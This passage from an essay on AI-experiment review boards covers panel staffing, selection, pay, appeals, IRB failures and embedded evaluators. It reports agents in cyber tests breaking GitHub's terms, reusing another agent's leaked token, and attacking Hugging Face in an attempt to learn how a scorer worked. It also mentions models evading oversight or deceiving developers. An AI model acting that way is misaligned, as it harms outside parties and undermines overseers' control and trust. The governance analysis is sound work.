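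The board also needs someone to speak for third parties, or it may overlook them. Open-source foundations, associations of hospital technology managers and groups of forum moderators could suggest people. Some of these organizations accept donations or free services from technology companies, so the board should ask about their funding as well as the candidate's. The person should know what happens at a small software project or a hospital when something goes wrong, but doesn't need a mandate from everyone who could be harmed.

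Lay members are there to question risks that specialists accept because everyone in their field takes them. The board can find them easily if it advertises or draws names at random instead of asking acquaintances. They usually have few conflicts of interest, but almost anyone with a pension owns a little of the large technology companies. A sensible rule would ignore diversified funds and exclude anyone who directly holds a substantial number of shares in these companies.

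The lawyer's job is to notice when a plan could break the law or someone else's rules. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, confirmed that some of the agents' actions in AISI's test broke its terms of service. A lawyer could have asked beforehand what would happen if an agent opened an account there. The applicant's own lawyers know its contracts, but they must protect the applicant, which may mean advising it to say as little as possible to a victim. The voting lawyer should therefore come from elsewhere, such as a university or a legal charity.

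All members should declare their shares, recent employers, research funding and job applications. Anyone who has worked for the applicant in the past two years, or holds its shares, should give evidence instead of voting. A much longer ban would exclude too many of the people who understand current models. Each specialist seat also needs an alternate, because removing a member with a conflict could otherwise leave the board without its only engineer.

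### Staffing two experiments

Suppose a company wants to run a cyber test with safeguards off, and says its agents need internet access because it can't predict which tools they will download. Another team plans a persuasion trial in which volunteers discuss a disputed policy with a chatbot and learn only afterwards that it was trying to change their minds. Both experiments need full review. A panel of seven could keep the same four members for both reviews and change the other three.

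| Seat | Cyber test | Persuasion trial |
|---|---|---|
| Two lay members | Stay | Stay |
| Outside AI researcher | Stays | Stays |
| Lawyer | Stays, and checks rules on computer misuse and online accounts | Stays, and checks rules on consent and privacy |
| Safeguards | A network security engineer | An experienced member of an ethics committee |
| Hazard | An investigator of computer break-ins | A psychologist who studies persuasion |
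| People at risk | An open-source maintainer | Someone who has often volunteered for online experiments |

In the cyber test, the engineer might allow downloads from a short list of sites, block everything else, and insist on watching somebody shut down a practice run. The investigator would ask what one agent could leave behind for another. In AISI's test, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The maintainer would want to know whether an agent could submit code or send messages to strangers, neither of which has anything to do with downloading tools. AISI had not told its agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. The panel should require such instructions, but the engineer would still have to block prohibited connections in case the agents ignored them.

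A lay member could ask how a stranger who received an odd message would find out that it came from a test, and whom they should call. During AISI's test, a member of the public was suspicious of the agent's code and opened it in a secure environment, but someone else might not be so careful.

For the persuasion trial, a network engineer would do little beyond protecting the transcripts. The psychologist could say whether a correction at the end usually removes a false belief. The ethics committee member would check that people can withdraw their data once they learn the truth. The experienced volunteer may know whether participants read an explanation that appears after they have been paid. A lay member might suggest a policy that matters less to the participants' own decisions, such as a zoning rule instead of a vaccine.

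Some safety research needs both sets of specialists. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should measure "harmful capability uplift", which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm. For example, if 30 of 100 volunteers complete a dangerous task with a model's help and 10 of another 100 complete it without, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Such a study puts volunteers in an uncomfortable position and may teach some of them to do something dangerous. A panel would need a specialist in the task and someone who knows how to protect participants, so it might have eight or nine members.

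### A fixed board or a rotating one?

A fixed board could handle both experiments if it were large enough. With the same four general members and three specialists for each of four fields (cybersecurity, persuasion, biology and cryptography), it would have 16 members, which is within the usual range. But only three of the 16 would specialize in the field of the experiment under review, compared with three of seven on a rotating panel.

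Fixed boards have advantages because their members remember past decisions and learn to understand one another, and applicants can't influence who hears their case. A visiting specialist may not know that the board rejected a similar plan in the spring, but the four permanent members can supply most of that memory, especially if they keep good records. They would probably need to work about half-time. Axon's old board had only two official meetings a year, and a company can't wait six months for an answer.

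Rotating specialists should be able to vote, unlike an IRB's consultants, whose advice the members can ignore. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could give outside experts temporary voting rights on specific issues. A small core with rotating specialists therefore seems the better choice for any organization that runs several kinds of risky experiment. A security firm that runs only cyber tests could reasonably keep the same seven people for every review.

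The core could also serve several companies. Schuett and colleagues note that an external board with more than one client might build more expertise and spread its costs. Such a board would also notice if two competitors relied on the same faulty test environment, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

### Who should choose the members?

A company can appoint a board fastest, because it needs nobody's permission and knows many of the experts, but it also has the strongest reason to choose people who will agree with it. Google's council collapsed within days partly because the company had picked its members privately. Schuett and colleagues say the first appointments are particularly important and will often need a formation committee with enough time and expertise. After that, the board could choose its own new members, as Yoshino and Lemos also want. This would keep the company out of later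 appointments, but the board may keep choosing people like its existing members. Jordan warns that earlier review systems suffered from stacked membership and capture by powerful interests.

Governments can claim to act for everyone, and they can check members' backgrounds and pay them from taxes. But a government may favor its own country's companies, and a new administration could replace the whole board. A commission that OpenAI convened to advise it on its nonprofit structure concluded in 2025 that AI was "too important to entrust to any one sector", whether private or government, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*. That is a good reason to divide the appointments among sectors, although it doesn't settle who should make which ones.

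Professional bodies are better placed to judge whether someone is competent. Jordan names IEEE and the international standards organization ISO as possible hosts for review above the national level. IEEE could keep a list of qualified containment engineers, much as medical colleges certify surgeons. But many of its members work for technology companies, and engineers have no better claim than anyone else to choose who speaks for the public.

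Choosing members by lot makes a board nearly impossible to stack, and people already accept the method for juries. It works well for lay seats, where the main qualification is having no stake in the outcome. Some people will decline, so the board would have to pay those who accept and fit meetings around their jobs. But a random draw is a poor way to find rare knowledge. If one adult in 200 maintains software that other people use, a draw of two people would include a maintainer only about 1 percent of the time.

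The methods work best in combination. Professional bodies could certify specialists, and each panel's specialists could be drawn at random from the certified list so that no company could pick a friendly engineer. Lay members could be drawn at random from the public, and organizations of maintainers, hospitals or research volunteers could nominate people to speak for those at risk. The company could object to a particular person for a stated reason, such as a job at a competitor, but could not propose a replacement.

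Somebody would still have to set this up. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and that it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other companies to discuss safer practices for high-risk tests. A group like that could act as the formation committee if it included a few people from outside the industry.

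### Pay, training and secrecy

Unpaid seats would go mostly to retired people and to specialists whose employers let them attend. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended, or $15,000 for a year with two meetings. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly received six-figure salaries for part-time work. That board had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year, or about $900,000 per member, though much of that presumably paid for staff and research. An AI panel would need a smaller budget, but its permanent members would need a proper part-time salary. Visiting specialists and people who speak for those at risk should get the same daily rate, so that the maintainer isn't the only one who loses money by attending.

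The source of a board's funding matters as much as the amount. A board that sells reviews one at a time has more reason to please its customers than one funded through a trust, as Meta's Oversight Board is. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (2026) reports that commercial IRBs review a growing share of research on experimental drugs, and warns that private-equity ownership can create conflicts of interest that affect their reviews. Such conflicts are a problem for any plan to make AI boards compete for business. Companies could instead pay into a common fund based on how much risky testing they do, regardless of what the board decides.

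Training should mostly be practice on real cases. New members could read the plan for a test that went wrong, without knowing the result, and write down what they would have asked. Lay members would learn which of their questions matter, and engineers would learn whether anyone else understood their explanations. The exercise could also reveal that a candidate is unsuitable before a real test depends on them.

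Members will have to sign confidentiality agreements, because a plan may describe an unreleased model or an unfixed flaw. The agreements should let members question employees without a manager present. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information or bury it in long documents, even unintentionally, and suggest that a board build relationships with a few trusted employees.

Requiring every member to have a security clearance would be a mistake, since it could exclude most of the lay members and nearly everyone from abroad. In most cases, only the specialists need the dangerous details. The investigator could read about an unrepaired flaw and confirm that a shorter description for the other members is accurate. The maintainer doesn't need to know how an attack works to explain what would happen if an agent tried it on a volunteer project. If a decision depends on information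 that only cleared members can see, the panel should include lay people who have agreed to the security checks. Confidentiality agreements should expire once a company has released the model and repaired the flaw, or experts who want to keep publishing will refuse to serve.

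## What powers should the board have, and who should check it?

A panel with well-chosen members and secure funding could still approve a dangerous test because nobody looked closely, or refuse a safe one because its members feared blame. Ethics committees have made both mistakes. In the United States, federal officials can inspect these committees and suspend research at an institution, but they tend to step in after a death or a complaint. Otherwise, few people outside a committee know how well it works.

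### Coast IRB and the device that did not exist

In 2008, investigators from the Government Accountability Office invented a company, a researcher, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They forged the researcher's medical license and sent a trial plan to three commercial IRBs. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009), testimony to Congress, reports that one board judged the device "probably very safe" and approved the trial unanimously. The fake company had claimed that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device. The board asked for a consent form that a fifth-grader could understand, but it did not check the agency's public database or see the animal studies mentioned in the plan.

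The other two boards asked for information that the investigators lacked the expertise to invent. One wanted the animal results, and a member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But even these two careful boards did not question the forged license. GAO had picked boards that required little paperwork, so its test can't show how many boards would have approved the device. However, a company with something to hide would probably choose boards in the same way.

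GAO also created a fake IRB, whose office was a mailbox and whose advertisements promised "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others inquired. The health department registered the fake board online and then accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. Three federal employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month and did not check whether the information was true. Officials told Kutz that closer checks would not be worthwhile even with more resources, because a fraud would probably be discovered when the company applied for federal money. The surgery trial was privately funded, so that safeguard would not have protected its patients.

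The board that approved the device was Coast IRB of Colorado Springs. Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, complained that no real client had ever defrauded it (Applied Clinical Trials, *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful*, 2009). In a statement quoted by ProPublica, Coast admitted it had been wrong to think its members' professional credentials protected it. It soon agreed to stop reviewing new studies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, and by the end of April it was closing (Koustas, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*, 2009).

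BioWorld reported that Bart Stupak, the congressman whose committee requested the test, wanted to know whether researchers were choosing boards for speed and price. In 2002 the Food and Drug Administration considered making researchers tell a board about earlier reviews by other boards, but it dropped the idea in 2006. So a researcher refused by one board can usually try another without mentioning the refusal. Nobody has good figures on how often this happens, partly because boards rarely publish their refusals.

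The Common Rule requires a board to keep minutes, but not to publish them. The minutes must record the votes and the reasons for refusing a study or asking for changes. A board that refuses a study must also explain why in writing and let the researcher respond. It has no similar duty to explain an approval, so approvals can leave the least detailed record, even though they are the decisions most likely to hurt somebody.

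Appeals are weak too. An American researcher appeals mainly to the board that refused the study, since university officials can't overrule it. In Britain's health service, a different committee can review the application again. Neither system lets a bystander appeal against an approval.

### A death at Johns Hopkins

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at a Johns Hopkins asthma center, volunteered for a study of how the lungs keep their airways open. She inhaled the drug hexamethonium, fell ill, and died on 2 June. Reports from the 1950s had linked the drug to lung damage, but neither the researcher nor the board had found them. The researcher also did not promptly report to the board that an earlier volunteer had developed a cough.

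On 19 July, federal officials suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Hopkins' medical institutions. They found that the board had not discussed most new studies individually at its meetings. Within days they let research restart in stages, though many of the riskier studies needed a new review first.

Hopkins' board had been too permissive, but the suspension also penalized researchers who had nothing to do with the asthma study. Whitney, who tried to count the deaths caused by slow review, argues that shutdowns like this taught boards to protect their institutions first. The evidence for this is mostly testimony from people who work with boards. The suspension did some good, since Hopkins added boards and staff, but it also gave administrators elsewhere another reason to fear missing a danger more than causing a delay.

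Boards fail in two opposite ways. A permissive board approves nearly everything, usually because it earns money from applicants, has too many plans to read, or doesn't want to upset colleagues. The people who might be hurt are strangers who may never learn that the board existed. A defensive board delays or refuses studies to protect itself, because it will get the blame for an accident but no credit for a useful discovery.

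An AI company's own board is more likely to be too permissive, since the company wants its tests to go ahead and the people who might be harmed are outside the company. But a public scandal could make the same board too defensive within a week. Harsher penalties would make the board less permissive but more defensive, so a better check would examine how carefully it decided, as well as whether anyone was hurt.

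### Evaluators move into the companies

In the autumn of 2026 the leading AI companies began letting outsiders look at their internal work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. The company argued that evaluators must know how to test frontier models and should not own its shares. Six METR staff members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto publication.

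OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company under agreed terms.

| Assessment | People and time | What they can see | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Much of what an employee can | Anthropic can require redactions |
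| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, tests and internal use of models, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but Apollo may explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, some internal tests, and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
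| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Three people for six days | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board | OpenAI could redact anything that was not public |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, and it can bring disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's directors, which will also receive the unredacted report.

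The ban on publishing about internal-only models leaves a serious gap. The prototype that did most of the damage in July was an internal-only model, so under these terms Transluce could have reported on a similar model to the directors but not to the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

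*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the public hears about them. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that somebody could exploit, but less so for a finding that nobody had reviewed a test, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's new safety program fell far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge.

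EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo then said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. The public could learn about the limits less than three weeks after the pilot's announcement because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the pilot's conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency". They stop a company from presenting a restricted inspection as a full one, though they can't give an assessor the missing evidence.

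METR had a similar right at Anthropic. In its October assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the conclusions depended on it. Anthropic said it removed the evidence because it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders have to take much of that assessment on trust, but they know how much. A reviewer who sees both the full and public versions can also judge whether the cuts were reasonable. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance.

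Assessors who refuse payment avoid one of the pressures that can make a commercial IRB lenient, but they still need the company's permission to do another assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which confidential details METR could reveal. If an assessor publishes a harsh report, the company might offer it a narrower agreement next time.

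None of these assessors approves experiments. They would be well placed to check a review board by comparing what it was told with what they see inside the company. They should not also sit on the board, because they would then be checking their own decisions.

### Six days inside OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside investigation of an AI accident so far. Two of the investigators worked for METR, and the third was chief scientist at Redwood Research. They accepted no payment. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice, and the extra time led them to revise their report substantially.

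The instructions limited agents to one specified vulnerability in each task, and the agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. Most of the attackers seem to have wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked more than they wanted the answers. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI was not using one, so they could have passed with answers they had already worked out.

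The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the models and their behavior. It excluded the safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned repairs and the earlier trouble during training. A review board would most need to understand the decision to resume the experiments. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments" on 7 July, but do not say who gave it or on what evidence.

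OpenAI supplied the data, and the investigators could not run the prototype themselves. They used an estimated $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, because three people could not have read them in the time available. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack were instances of the same model. The investigators found no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. A company that wants a credible investigation should let outsiders use a model that was not involved in the accident.

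METR had asked for much more in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted independent researchers to run every model involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. It also wanted companies to log incidents systematically. METR had already documented 44 cases across several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions. A full investigation could take weeks or months, which is a long time to pause research, so METR suggested publishing basic facts sooner.

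Companies can refuse all of this. After the report appeared, one critic wrote on an internet forum that investigators should have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other accidents. The critic added that the law should compel companies to cooperate if they won't do so voluntarily. The agency can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine an airline or write safety rules, and lawyers can't use its official conclusions about the cause in a suit for damages. Separating the investigation from punishment and lawsuits makes it easier for people to admit mistakes.

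A similar agency for AI could ask who approved the 7 July restart, and the company could not rule the question out of scope. It could also compare accidents across companies. It would need staff who understand frontier models. Congress would have to decide how severe an incident must be before the agency steps in, and near misses should count too.

### What three state laws ask about unreleased models

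California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some internal work. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from their own use of a model that evades oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. But the law requires a public report on a model only when the company releases that model.

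The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A test that might disrupt one small company would fall far below that. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts under narrower conditions. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report it.

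New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

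Audits could reveal whether a company follows its own rules for internal models, which a published framework can't show. Their scope will probably depend on what the company promised in that framework. None of the three states requires a company to get approval before a dangerous experiment. A modest amendment to their existing laws could require each framework to name who approves such experiments and each incident report to include the approval.

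### Advice, approval and the power to stop

An advisory board doesn't make the final decision, so it can speak freely and has less reason to be defensive. But it is useless if researchers ignore its advice, as they ignored the Zurich committee's advice on the Reddit experiment. A company could make advice harder to ignore by requiring any executive who overrules it to sign a written explanation and send copies to the directors and an outside assessor. If an accident followed, the explanation would show who had accepted the risk.

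If the board has binding power, the company can't start a test without its approval. This protects outsiders better if the board is careful, but a permissive board gives the company an excuse, and a defensive one can block good research. Binding power therefore makes sense only for experiments that need full review, and only if somebody checks the board. A company can grant this power by contract, but it could later withdraw it unless a law or a settlement with a regulator prevents that. California and Delaware have already required one such power, over OpenAI's releases, as a condition of the company's restructuring.

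A board can't meet quickly enough to stop a test in which an agent is already breaking into a server, so one person on duty should be able to end the run without asking its leaders. That person should not have to prove that the danger is real, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes some computing time and a day's work, while a late one may allow strangers to be harmed. AISI's security team used this kind of authority well when it noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems.

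Restarting an experiment should require more people to agree than stopping it, because the researchers want their results and may be behind schedule by then. The board should approve the restart after an independent engineer has explained what happened and tested the repair. It could decide within a day or two, since it would already know the experiment.

### Safeguards against both failures

Publishing the reasons for approvals as well as refusals would expose a permissive board. An approval might state that an engineer tested the sandbox's internet connection on a certain date and found it closed. A refusal should identify who could be hurt and how, which would make it harder to refuse out of vague fear. Companies could remove dangerous details and delay publication until they had fixed any flaw, as long as the board could disclose what kind of information was missing. Publication may tempt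 members to write their reasons with newspapers in mind, so they should record them before the test, when nobody knows the result. Boards should also share their refusals with one another, and applicants should have to declare any past refusals, so that a company can't quietly look for an easier board.

An ordinary appeal helps against a defensive board but not a permissive one, because an applicant won't appeal an approval. The member who speaks for third parties should therefore be able to send an approval to a second panel. That panel should be made up of people who took no part in the first decision, and it should decide once, within a week, to prevent endless delay.

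Deadlines stop a defensive board from blocking research by never deciding, but they can also make a busy board rush its reviews. If the board misses its two-week deadline, the research plan could go to the second panel automatically, and the board could publish how often this happens. A company that floods the board with applications should pay for more reviewers.

Liability works best when it falls on the company. A company that must compensate outsiders harmed by a test, even one the board approved, has a reason to want careful reviewers. Personal liability would push board members toward refusing everything. In 2001, participants in a cancer vaccine trial in Tulsa, Oklahoma, sued individual members of the institutional review board along with the researchers. A federal court dismissed the case the next year, but a volunteer who maintains free software is unlikely to join a board if one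 honest mistake could cost them their house. Members should lose their protection only for misconduct, such as hiding a financial interest.

Audits of past decisions can catch both failures if the auditors look at refusals too. Suppose a board approved 200 plans, ten of them carelessly. A random sample of 20 approvals would include at least one careless one about two times in three. Auditors should first read each plan without knowing the result, because almost any approval looks foolish after an accident. They could also borrow GAO's method and send the board two invented plans, a dangerous one that sounds routine and a harmless one that sounds alarming. A good board would stop the first and approve the second. Unlike GAO, which can only report and recommend, the auditors should have the authority to make a board act on what they find.

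Matching incidents to approvals would show which kinds of decision go wrong. The company could label every run with the number of its approval, or of the exemption that let it start without one, and include that number in every incident report. If accidents kept happening in tests that one reviewer had approved alone, the full board should review those tests instead. If 300 independent tests of one kind ran without an incident, the true incident rate would probably be below about 1 percent, and the board could consider relaxing its conditions. That estimate would hold only for similar models, and only if the company was looking for incidents, which can be hard to find even then, since Anthropic missed one of its own until it searched a second time.
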